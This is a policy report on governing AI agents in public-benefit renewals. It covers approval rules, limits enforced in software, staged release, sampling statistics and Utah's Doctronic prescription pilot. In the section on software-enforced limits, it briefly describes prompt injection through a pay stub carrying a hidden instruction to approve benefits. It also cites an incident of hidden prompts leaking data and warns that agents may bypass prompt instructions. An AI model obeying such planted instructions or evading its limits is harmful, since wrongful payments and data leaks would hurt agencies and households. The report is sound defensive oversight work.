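
### Who answers when a chain crosses agencies and vendors

Suppose the state's labour department changes the layout of its wage file on a Friday. A vendor's software puts the figures in the wrong columns, a model from another company accepts them, and on Monday the example agency's agent reduces several hundred benefits.

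The benefits agency sent the letters, so it should have to put things right for the households. The Governance Institute of Australia takes a similar view of organisations in general, in a white paper described in IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*. It argues that an agent is not a legal entity, so the organisation that uses it remains responsible, and that every agent should have a named owner.

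It is harder to decide which organisations should find the fault, repair it and pay for it. The labour department may have been entitled to change the wage file, and each vendor may have met its contract. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that requiring developers to disclose information doesn't solve it. A vendor could have disclosed everything it knew about its software without knowing that the wage file would change.

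OMB encourages federal agencies to get a product's known limits in writing from the vendor, test the product in real conditions and keep monitoring it after they award the contract. These sensible steps cover an agency's dealings with its vendor, but the wage file came from another department, probably under a data-sharing agreement that predates the agent.

New York's standard contract clauses go further in some respects. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) reports that they require AI vendors to give 90 days' written notice before any deployment and allow the state to demand independent audits. The notice could stop a vendor from switching on agent features without telling the state. An audit might establish who caused Monday's reductions, but only long after the households had gone without the money.

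Other organisations appear not to have solved this either. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners across several regions and sectors. PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), reports that none of the 25 organisations gave agents unlimited autonomy, and that responsibility between organisations was one of the remaining problems. Only 25 of the 74 organisations contacted agreed to take part, and nine of those were Japanese, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common either finding is.

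A list of emergency contacts would help, but the benefits agency shouldn't depend on it. If four organisations have to act and each responds within an hour 90% of the time, all four will respond within an hour only about 66% of the time, assuming their delays are unrelated. The agency needs to be able to stop its own agent without anyone else's agreement. It can then use its contracts and data-sharing agreements to settle who repairs the data, who identifies the affected households and who pays.

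### What happens when several agents interact

Suppose the example agency adds an agent that looks for overpayments. The renewal agent misreads a pay stub and records twice the household's true income. The overpayment agent reads that figure, concludes the household has received too much for months, and drafts a demand for repayment. A reviewer who compares the two results finds they agree, but both depend on the same misread pay stub.

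Each agent might have passed its own assessment, and an inventory with one row per use case would not show that the agents are connected. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs. The agency can trace which agents save values that other agents read, and test only those pairs together.

Agents acting for members of the public could create a different kind of interaction with a state's agents. Biometric Update reports that people in Ukraine can already request income certificates through a government AI service, and that Singapore has tested an agent that guided people through a mock application for social assistance. An applicant's agent that received no confirmation might send the same pay stubs repeatedly, and a state's renewal agent might treat each copy as a change of income. The state could not fully test for this because it would not control the applicants' agents.

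NIST started work on agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Better protocols should make agents less likely to misinterpret each other's messages. They would also make agents easier to connect, so the number of interactions could grow before agencies know how to supervise them. NIST promised guidelines in the following months, but the announcement set no requirements.

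This is still mostly a future problem for state agencies. But the repayment example requires only two agents, and an agency could create that situation by buying both from the same vendor.

### Who supervises between approvals

If the example agency's AI committee meets once a month, the agent completes about 132,000 renewals between meetings. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether public bodies have anyone to supervise an agent during such a gap. It draws on a review of research on agents and public administration, followed by interviews with six German officials, each from a different agency: three federal, two state and one municipal.

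The officials said that particular events triggered the approval process. A project team consulted the data protection or security staff when it started a project, used a new kind of data, moved beyond a prototype or added a feature. After approval, people did not generally regard oversight as a continuing task.

Officials often described relations between project teams and compliance staff as adversarial. Compliance units could veto a project, and some teams cut back their plans before showing them to these units. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, and just one official mentioned an AI governance body with formal authority. Projects went better when specialists from different departments worked on them together.

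Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents would worsen three problems these bodies already have. Oversight would have to be continuous, because an agent generates too many events to refer each one to a separate compliance unit. It would also need people who understand both the technology and the casework, because a security specialist may not recognise a wrong income figure and a caseworker may not know how to read the agent's log. Finally, departments would have to coordinate more closely, since agents use tools and data that belong to several of them.

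They propose coordinating supervision centrally but carrying it out mostly inside the operating departments. At the example agency, a central AI office might set common rules, test the agent before launch and arrange audits, while a supervisor in the benefits unit would follow the agent's work during the day. Caseworkers' screens would use terms from their job, and technical staff would have a separate display. The design would also account for gaps that older systems leave in the record, such as when the mailroom is slow to scan letters.

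Schmitz and colleagues want to keep some central oversight because a tool may influence the judgement of the caseworkers who supervise it. Another good reason is that a benefits unit with a large backlog has an incentive to keep the agent running, so the central office should be able to stop it too.

Moving supervision into the benefits unit also takes staff time. The German officials said employees outside the digital units had little capacity for such work and often saw extra oversight duties as a burden. If two of the example agency's 30 reviewers watched the agent all day, the others would review 896 cases instead of 960, a modest loss if the two supervisors found a repeated fault on the first morning.

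Six interviews can't establish how common any of this is, even in Germany. The researchers found the officials through an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so the officials may know more about AI than most of their colleagues. American states have different laws and administrative traditions, and Schmitz and colleagues caution against applying the findings directly elsewhere. The officials also described existing digital projects rather than agents under continuous supervision. The interviews are reasonable evidence that approval can be a one-off event in such bodies, but the proposed remedy has not been tested.

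New York offers some evidence that agencies can have a policy without knowing how to carry it out. In April 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of four agencies, which Sofi describes. It found that the state's AI policy did not give agencies enough guidance to meet its expectations. A year later, the governor announced that AI Pro, an assistant that 1,200 employees had been testing, would go to the full state workforce of more than 100,000.

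AI Pro drafts and summarises, so its expansion doesn't show what would happen with a renewal agent. The audit also doesn't show that the weak guidance harmed anyone. But if four agencies struggled to apply a general policy to ordinary AI tools, they would probably find it harder to apply one to software that acts all day.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls the tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures "intermediate instruments." For the example agency, one could be a single page that states who compares the reviewers' corrections at 10 a.m., 1 p.m. and 4 p.m., how many similar errors should worry them, and who can stop the agent if the deputy director is away.

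### Extending the frameworks or replacing them

NASCIO believes its earlier recommendations on generative AI "still stand" for agents. It advises states to update their policies, involve the offices whose work the agents will do, introduce agents gradually and make sure people can stop them. Australia's government similarly kept the existing requirements of its technical standard for AI in force and issued an addendum on agents, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

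The practical case for this is strong. Staff already know the existing forms, and a new framework could take years to write. NIST's four functions are broad enough to cover every question in the table above. For example, an agency could record the agent's permissions under *map* and its hourly limit under *manage*. Schmitz and colleagues describe agents as making familiar problems worse, which also fits this view.

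Those who want larger changes doubt that extra fields on a form can fix a framework's basic assumptions. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that periodic reviews can't keep pace with agents and that governance must become continuous and rely more on technology. Gardhouse and colleagues think policymakers in the EU and elsewhere will need to change course soon. But their evidence comes mainly from the EU Act, and it is harder for legislators to amend a statute than for a state agency to add a page to a voluntary framework.

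Extension is the better choice for a single agency. Without waiting for others, the example agency can define the agent's permissions, record who granted its authority, set an hourly limit and name a supervisor for each shift. It can't assign duties to the labour department on its own, or control the agents that applicants use. Those matters need agreements between agencies, and perhaps legislation.

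International guidance may eventually help. In September 2026, officials from several governments introduced a new OECD working group in *Governing with agentic AI*. They believe agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. They are still trying to understand what governing with agentic AI should look like in practice, so guidance may not be ready for an agency that plans to launch next year.

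The example agency can test its extended form by rehearsing Monday's wage-file fault. Staff would get only the information they would have on the day, and someone would time them as they stopped the agent, found the affected households and reached the labour department. If they spent the first hour working out who was allowed to stop the agent, the form would need another revision before launch.

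## Setting what the agent may do without approval

Since the example agency can't read 6,000 renewals a day, it must decide in advance which kinds of action the agent may take alone. An official approves a written rule for a class of actions, and reviewers approve only the cases outside it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) points out that in automated operations, an executive may already have exercised authority by approving the objectives, thresholds and permissions. Oversight then concerns that policy and its exceptions. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but it describes the example agency's position well.

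### Signing a rule instead of a case

If the agent continues 5,400 benefits a day under one rule, it will continue 351,000 in a quarter, about as many as one reviewer could approve in 50 years. The person who signs the rule should therefore have the legal power to decide those cases. At the example agency, this is the deputy director for eligibility. A lawyer can check that the rule is lawful, and the security office can check that software can enforce it, but neither should sign in the deputy director's place.

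A rule for Medicaid renewals might look like this:

> Until 30 June, version 4 of the renewal agent may continue a household's coverage without approval if the household's identity matches exactly, its reported income is within 10% of the wage record, and its coverage does not shrink. The agent may do this up to 700 times an hour. Every other renewal goes to a reviewer. This permission ends early if the model, a database or an instruction changes.

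The deputy director also needs the evidence behind the rule, including its caveats. Caveats can disappear as an analysis passes from one person to the next, which Hill calls "qualification attrition." The testers might write that the agent made no errors in 300 closed cases, nearly all from households with one earner, and whoever writes the briefing might shorten this to "no errors in testing." Even 300 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, or 54 wrong continuations a day.

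When the rule expires, the agent should go back to prior approval for every case. The queue would then grow by about 5,000 cases a day. Managers would notice, but households would also wait, so the agency should start the next review at least a month before the expiry date.

### The objection that this is unpublished rulemaking

If the agency tells the agent to treat an undated pay stub as fortnightly, the agent will apply that instruction to every such case in the state, and no household will have seen it. The instruction may count as a rule that needs public notice and comment, as in the *Ledgerwood* case. Many state procedure laws define a rule broadly, as a statement of general application that carries out law or policy, though they usually exempt internal management.

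An agency could reply that caseworkers have always followed manuals and office habits, and that a written instruction is easier to inspect than a habit. This is true, but a caseworker could depart from the manual when it didn't fit a household's circumstances. The agency might also worry that publishing the 10% income margin would show dishonest applicants how much income they can hide.

The agency can publish every instruction that changes what a household must do or what it receives, and put those instructions through formal rulemaking where state law requires it. The instruction on how to treat undated pay stubs clearly belongs in that group, while the list of databases the agent may read is internal. The income margin is a harder case because it determines who waits for a reviewer. The agency could disclose that a margin exists but show its size only to auditors.

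Rulemaking can take months, but staff may need to correct a misreading the same afternoon. A temporary instruction with a short expiry date would let them do so, as long as nobody renews it indefinitely to avoid public comment.

### Sorting the eight steps

Staff begin with the law. If it reserves a step to a person, that step needs prior approval however harmless it seems. For the other steps, staff consider the worst mistake the agent could plausibly make:

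- **Severity:** What would it do to the household if nobody noticed?
- **Reversibility:** Could the agency put the household back where it was? Correcting the database isn't enough if the family has missed its rent.
- **Time:** Would the harm occur before a reviewer could examine the case?

The agent may act without approval when the harm would be slight or the agency could easily undo the action before it mattered. A hold period suits an action that is easy to cancel before it takes effect but awkward to reverse afterwards. The agent should need prior approval for an action that would cause serious harm the agency couldn't fully repair. The agency should prohibit the agent from taking an action if the harm would be serious and the file doesn't contain what a reviewer would need to judge the action. For example, a reviewer usually can't tell from the file whether a request to pay a benefit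 into a different bank account is genuine.

Some steps contain both mild and severe actions, so staff have to split those steps. The table below uses 1,200 document requests a day at three minutes each, as before. The other assumptions are that 2% of renewals lack an exact identity match, that each of these takes three minutes to check, and that the agent proposes to reduce or end the benefit in 10% of cases. That makes 600 "proposed denials" a day, 100 more than the earlier figure for adverse actions, which leaves some margin.

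| Step | Severity of a mistake | Can the agency undo it? | Time until harm | What the agent may do | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Low for reading, high for a request with a deadline | Only partly, once the household misses a deadline | About ten days | Read freely; 300 requests need approval | 15 |
| 2. Identity | High, it can mix two households' files | Yes, before step 8 | When step 8 runs | Attach exact matches freely; 120 others need approval | 6 |
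| 3. Documents | As for intake | As for intake | About ten days | Read freely; 900 requests need approval | 45 |
| 4. Data match | Low | Yes, the record doesn't change | None until a later step | Query listed databases freely | 0 |
| 5. Income | High if the figure stands | Yes, before step 8 | When step 8 runs | Save a draft freely | 0 |
| 6. Eligibility | High if the amount stands | Yes, before step 8 | When step 8 runs | Save a draft freely | 0 |
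| 7. Decision | Moderate for continuing, high for reducing or ending | Partly | Days | Continue after a hold period; 600 proposed denials need approval | 120 |
| 8. Notice and payment | High | Only partly | Hours or days | Carry out step 7; changing the bank account is prohibited | 0 |

The total is 186 of the 195 hours available. The hold at step 7 makes steps 2, 5 and 6 safe enough to run without approval. Otherwise, the agent would send the letter almost at once, leaving the agency no time to correct a draft.

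These hours don't include time spent correcting errors. If one in ten proposed denials is wrong and reviewers catch 62% of those, they will find 37 errors a day. Correcting them at half an hour each would bring the total to about 205 hours, so the agency would need two more reviewers or less work for the ones it has. Document requests are the best place to look for time savings. If a quarter of them were for information already available in electronic data, removing them would save 15 hours a day.

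The company Dayos already sorts the work of its IT support agent in a similar way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the requester confirms the fix and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer approves the agent's proposed repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The account gives no error rates, and a password reset is much easier to reverse than a stopped benefit.

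### Letting the agent grant but not deny

Under the table's rules, the agent may continue or increase a benefit after a hold, but only a person may reduce or end one. The team can review 960 cases in a day, which is enough to cover the 600 proposed denials. Wisconsin's pandemic model worked this way, and so do Medicaid's automatic renewals. The design doesn't suit SNAP or Montana, where the legal duties described earlier apply to approvals too.

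The design offers good protection if the agent misreads fortnightly pay as weekly. The doubled incomes could add 180 proposed denials a day, raising the reviewers' workload to 222 hours. They would fall behind, but households would keep their Medicaid coverage while they waited, and managers could tell from the growing queue that something had changed. If the agent instead halved the incomes, those cases would go through as continuations without requiring review.

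Of the about 460 faulty cases a day, about 60 would be among the proposed denials and 400 among the continuations. If a quarter of those 400 led to overpayments of $100 a month for six months, each day's renewals would commit the state to $60,000 in overpayments. The reviewers would have nine hours left each day, enough to read about 45 of the 5,400 continuations, including perhaps three faulty ones. Overpayments can also hurt households, since the state may later ask for the money back, as Kansas did.

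**Deference to the proposed denial.** A reviewer whose queue contains only proposed denials knows the agent's answer before opening a file, and the agent is right nine times out of ten. Even if reviewers caught 62% of the wrong denials, they would miss 23 a day, or about 500 a month. The agency could mix in continuations and hide the agent's recommendation, but adding 100 continuations a day would take another 20 hours of review, which the team doesn't have.

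**Harm from steps that look neutral.** The agent can harm a household without formally denying it a benefit. It might continue a benefit at last year's amount when a rent increase qualifies the household for more, keep asking for documents, or leave an awkward case unfinished. The procedural closures in Medicaid happened even though the program's automatic renewals couldn't end anyone's coverage.

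The rule should therefore send a case to a person if it has no outcome by a set date, or if the agent wants to request documents a second time. It should also treat a continuation as a denial if the amount is less than the household appears to be due. With those additions and a larger sample of continuations, letting the agent grant but not deny is a sensible starting point for Medicaid, because reviewers spend most of their time on cases where a mistake could leave someone without care.

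### Limits that software can enforce

An instruction in the agent's prompt is a weak way to enforce these limits. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such instructions, and prefers fixed controls in the surrounding software. For example, if the agent has no tool for changing a bank account, it can't change one even if it misreads a document.

NASCIO recommends eight practices to states, adapted from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The ten main risks it lists include hijacked goals, misused tools and abused credentials. In one incident it cites, hidden prompts caused an AI assistant to leak data. An applicant could similarly upload a pay stub containing a hidden instruction to approve their benefits renewal. This is especially dangerous when the agent can grant benefits without approval.

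| Practice NASCIO recommends | How the example agency might apply it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give minimum permissions | The agent can read wage records but can't edit them | It misreads a wage record |
| Require approval for high-risk actions | The payment system rejects a reduction without a reviewer's approval code | The reviewer approves a wrong reduction |
| Isolate tools and code | Software opens uploaded files where they can't reach other systems | A genuine pay stub has an unfamiliar layout |
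| Check plans against policy before acting | Ordinary software blocks a continuation if the identity match is inexact | Wrong data satisfies the policy |
| Cap use and spending | The agent stops at 700 continuations an hour | The number is normal but the cases are wrong |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Access to a file expires when the agent finishes the case | The agent misuses the file before then |
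| Verify the tool and its purpose | An ambiguous request goes to a person | The agent is confident and mistaken |
| Keep tamper-proof logs and monitor them | Staff can trace who changed an income figure | Harm occurs before anyone reads the log |

Nearly all of these practices could fail to catch a misread pay stub, so the agency has to choose its policy checks carefully. Software that compares the agent's income figure with the programme's limit will repeat the agent's mistake. If it instead compares the new benefit with last month's payment, it can block every unapproved reduction without knowing the household's income.

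Caps work best against large failures. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a new authorisation that specifies which records the agent may use and limits the total to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If the example agency set a cap this way on a day's renewals worth $1.8 million a month, with a 2% margin, the cap would stop the agent from paying everyone twice but would allow an extra $36,000. If the halved incomes led to 180 overpayments of $100, they would add only $18,000, so the cap would not stop them.

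Short-lived credentials can also enforce the expiry date. If the agent's permission to continue benefits expires automatically on 30 June, nobody has to remember to revoke it.

### What Singapore's framework recommends

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), says the framework advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, and to define significant checkpoints that need human approval. The framework is voluntary, but Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

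The framework separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what it can reach and change, from its autonomy, meaning how far it chooses its own steps. The two need different limits. If the example agency fixes the order of the eight steps, the agent will have little autonomy, but it can still do a lot of damage if it controls payments. IMDA recommends limiting the action-space to the minimum tools and data, and limiting autonomy with standard procedures that the agent must follow. It also advises organisations to prepare ways to take a faulty agent offline.

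IMDA suggests human checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. If the example agency applied these suggestions literally, a person would have to approve step 8 of every renewal, which would take 1,200 hours a day. But they are only suggestions, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. An agency still has to decide which letters and payments are serious enough to need approval.

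Version 1.5 followed in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It kept the basic approach from January, when IMDA had already asked for human approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions. It added complex systems and outside suppliers to the risk factors, and advised organisations to define which changes trigger a new review. It also suggested tracking how often and how quickly people override an agent, though override rates have the weaknesses described earlier.

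The Dayos and Terminal 3 examples were among the new case studies. In another case study, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents built into purchased software to the supplier's own products by default. States could easily adopt the same rule, which would stop a vendor's new agent feature from reaching the benefits system before anyone had assessed it. The case studies are still weak evidence, because they describe what companies did and rarely include data on whether it reduced errors.

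### How the limits fail

**Permissions grow for convenience.** Suppose staff tire of correcting addresses by hand and ask to have the agent do it. A month later, someone lets it resend returned letters. Each change is reasonable, and nobody asks the deputy director to sign again. Hill describes this kind of failure as permission for a bounded use silently becoming authority for a broader one. Guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies lists privilege escalation, in which a system gains more access than intended, as a risk.

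Some systems contribute to the problem by storing approvals. In a coding agent made by Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. The example agency could make every new permission expire with the main rule. Each month, it could also remove any permissions the agent has not used.

**Steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together.** The agent finds an old address in another agency's database and updates the household's record with it. It then sends a document request there with a ten-day deadline. Each step might have passed the sorting procedure, but together they can end a benefit because the household may not receive the request in time. A reviewer who checked the request against the updated record would see matching addresses and could miss the error.

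Staff should rate each step, and also rate likely combinations of steps by their effect on the household. Ordinary software could then block any deadline in the 30 days after the agent changes an address, unless the household has confirmed the change. Tencent's software has a comparable protection. If a developer has approved a command to fetch a web page and a similar command later appears with an instruction to write a file, the software can ask for approval again.

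**Approval comes too late.** The ten-day closures discussed earlier have this problem. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, partly avoids it when its agents draft reports on the source of customers' wealth. According to IMDA, people review the work after the agents assess the income documents, and also validate the final report. The example agency could require approval after step 5 for unusual incomes, before the agent uses them to decide eligibility.

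Even a well-placed approval step can fail if no reviewer is available. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Blocking a proposed denial protects the household because its benefits continue. But blocking a SNAP renewal can harm the household, since benefits stop at the end of the certification period unless someone renews them. If the approval system fails on the last working day of the month, blocking every action would cut off households that had met all their requirements. The agency has to decide each action's default before the system fails, and have enough merit-system staff on call to finish the SNAP renewals that can't wait.

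## Releasing the agent in stages

A signed rule limits what the agent may do, but the agency can start with less than the rule allows and expand in stages. At first, the agent runs alongside caseworkers, who decide each renewal as usual, and none of its output reaches a household. Next, its decisions take effect only after a person has reviewed each one. Later, they take effect by default while people review a sample. Finally, the agent works under periodic audit.

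### What should permit each move

For the example agency, a harmful error could mean one that wrongly ends a benefit or changes it by more than a set amount. The agency could then require the following:

| Move | Evidence that should permit it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| From running beside staff to full review | The agent makes no more harmful errors than caseworkers on the same renewals, counting wrongful denials | The deputy director, using figures from testers outside the benefits unit |
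| From full review to a sample | Experienced staff find no harmful error in a random sample of a size fixed in advance, and reviewers do well on a seeded-error test | The deputy director, if the central AI office agrees |
| From a sample to audit | Results stay steady for several months, including a busy period, and staff have rehearsed stopping the agent | The same two, after an outside auditor has checked the figures |

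The first stage saves no work, but it gives the agency the fairest way to compare the agent with its caseworkers. Where their answers differ, experienced staff should decide the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. They should also reread some cases where the answers agree, since both may be wrong. The agency can't learn from this stage how households would respond to the agent's letters, because nobody receives them.

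During full review, the agent can handle at most the 960 cases a day that people can approve, so the agency must keep enough caseworkers for the other 5,040.

Different actions can be at different stages. Decisions to continue Medicaid coverage might reach the audit stage while proposed denials stay under full review permanently. SNAP determinations can't move past full review because of the merit-system rule, and decisions covered by Montana's review duty can't either.

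### Utah's prescription pilot

The most detailed public record of a staged release in a US state is of Doctronic, a private health technology company that uses AI to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks pharmacy records, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common drugs and can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

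Doctronic runs this system under a waiver from Utah. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would not enforce certain rules against AI renewals. Doctronic remained subject to other laws, and injured patients could still sue. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

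The agreement sets three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what patients complained about. The state can end the agreement at any time.

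Other accounts of the phases differ. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited Politico in describing the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so that threshold would require at least 2,250 reviews, whereas the agreement requires reviews for 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, followed by random sampling. The state's April 2026 letter to its medical board supports the agreement's version of the first phase and describes physician review soon after each prescription in the second.

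### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Acting alone, the AI would have sent six or seven of every 100 requests to a pharmacy when the physician would have waited. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals too cautious.

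A second physician then reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate from 91%, because it excluded renewals the first physician had approved. If second physicians had reviewed every recommendation and were about as strict as the first ones, both physicians would have approved only about 85%.

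Doctronic's application to the state had reported a much higher figure. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, which Deseret News (2026) reported at launch as 99%. The main diagnosis matched in only 81%, and both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task from urgent care, so the drop from 99% to 91% doesn't mean the AI got worse. But a state relying on the first figure would have expected far fewer disagreements than physicians found.

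Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. According to a May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), pharmacy records lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings and some new diagnoses. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

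Some evidence is reassuring. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The state has begun an independent evaluation, but no results appear to be public. The published percentages are also given without the number of patients, so outsiders can't calculate how uncertain the percentages are.

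In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The original 12-month term ended later that month. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but no public record of one has surfaced. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* nevertheless advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". An agency releasing its own agent should publish the agent's current stage, so that households don't have to infer it from what the agent might later be allowed to do.

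### Who decides when to move on

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state declined, mainly because a physician was approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That review of every renewal gave the board and the state time to argue while no patient depended on the AI alone. They have since formed a joint working group.

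The letter says Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. The agreement lists what Doctronic will measure, including how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass marks, so an official could accept or reject 91% without breaking any written rule. Utah did set pass marks in its agreement with another company, Legion, and Doctronic's 91% would fall below them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

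Utah has also changed who takes part in these decisions. A third company, Nolla Health, began offering AI prescriptions for acne in October. It met with the medical board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

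A state agency that built its own agent would have both Doctronic's role and the regulator's. In the table above, people outside the benefits unit therefore do the testing, and the central office can refuse to move the agent to the next stage.

### What 250 reviews can prove

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's cases contain an error. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, the agency solves:

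(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 250 cases, *p* is about 1.2%. At 6,000 renewals a day, that would be 72 people.

| Cases reviewed, with no error | Error rate still plausible | People affected a day | Review time at 12 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 180 | 20 hours |
| 250 | 1.2% | 72 | 50 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 60 | 60 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18 | 200 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 6 | 599 hours |

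The example agency's reviewers have 195 hours a day between them, so they could review 2,995 cases in just over three days. An agency with this volume has little reason to stop at 250 cases. It should decide how many people it is prepared to affect and work out the sample size from that number.

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch 62% of errors, as in the seeded-error test, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, or 115 people a day, after they find no errors in 250 cases. Ruling out a 1% error rate would take 482 cases instead of 299. The agency can reduce this problem by having its most experienced staff do the release test without seeing the agent's answer.

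An agency that plans to accept one error needs 473 cases to rule out an error rate of 1%. It can't start with 299 cases and extend the sample only if an error turns up, because an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass that two-part test about 8% of the time, not the intended 5%.

The agent described earlier, which gets each step right 99% of the time, would very likely fail any of these tests. It has about a 9% chance of getting even 30 cases in a row entirely right. The agency could count only harmful errors, as the table of moves does, but it would have to define those errors before seeing the results. Otherwise the agent should stay under full review until it improves.

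The same caution applies to Legion's pass mark. It allows four disagreements in 250 requests, and a company that had exactly four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, since a physician may ask for a test that turns out to be unnecessary. But if the state wants a true disagreement rate under 2%, a score just over 98% on 250 requests is weak evidence of it.

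### When the record improves but the agent doesn't

Reviewers may relax as an agent's good record grows, so a falling override rate is a poor reason to promote it. If 7.7% of cases stayed faulty but the share of those that reviewers caught fell from 62% to 40%, the agent's errors would appear to have dropped by a third. The agency should plant known errors throughout full review to measure the share reviewers catch, and ignore any rise in their agreement with the agent that comes with a fall in that share.

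Rare groups are harder to check by sampling. A random sample of 299 cases would include about three from a group that makes up 1% of households, and has a 5% chance of including none. To rule out a 1% error rate within that group, the agency needs 299 clean cases from the group itself, which would take five days to collect if the group has 60 renewals a day. Until then, those households can stay under full review, even if everyone else moves to sampling.

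In Utah, the first 250 patients may be a poor guide to the next 10,000. With about 190 drugs covered, they average little more than one patient per drug, and most will probably be taking the most common ones. The state also scheduled its data on specific patient populations for later in the pilot. If those data arrive only after physicians have stopped approving every renewal, the patients the state knows least about will have lost that protection before anyone has checked the results for them. The May memorandum also acknowledges that nobody knows how people who choose to use the service differ from other patients.

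Agencies also have a financial reason to promote an agent, because most of the savings come when people stop reading every case. Reading all 6,000 renewals takes 1,200 hours a day, and a 5% audit takes 60. The difference is the work of about 175 reviewers. An official who needs that saving may call a borderline result a pass, or order another test after a failure. If an agent with a 1% error rate takes the 299-case test ten times, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The agency should fix the sample size and pass mark before each stage starts, and report every failed attempt to whoever approves the promotion.

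Utah's experience is mixed evidence for this objection. Doctronic was still under full review nine months after its public launch, and the state welcomed the AI's caution in the early results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes officials as saying they "aren't rushing" to reduce the review. But without patient numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the state held Doctronic back or the company hadn't yet reached 250 patients.

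### What should send the agent back

The evidence from a stage applies to the version of the agent that people tested. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny the tool first received.

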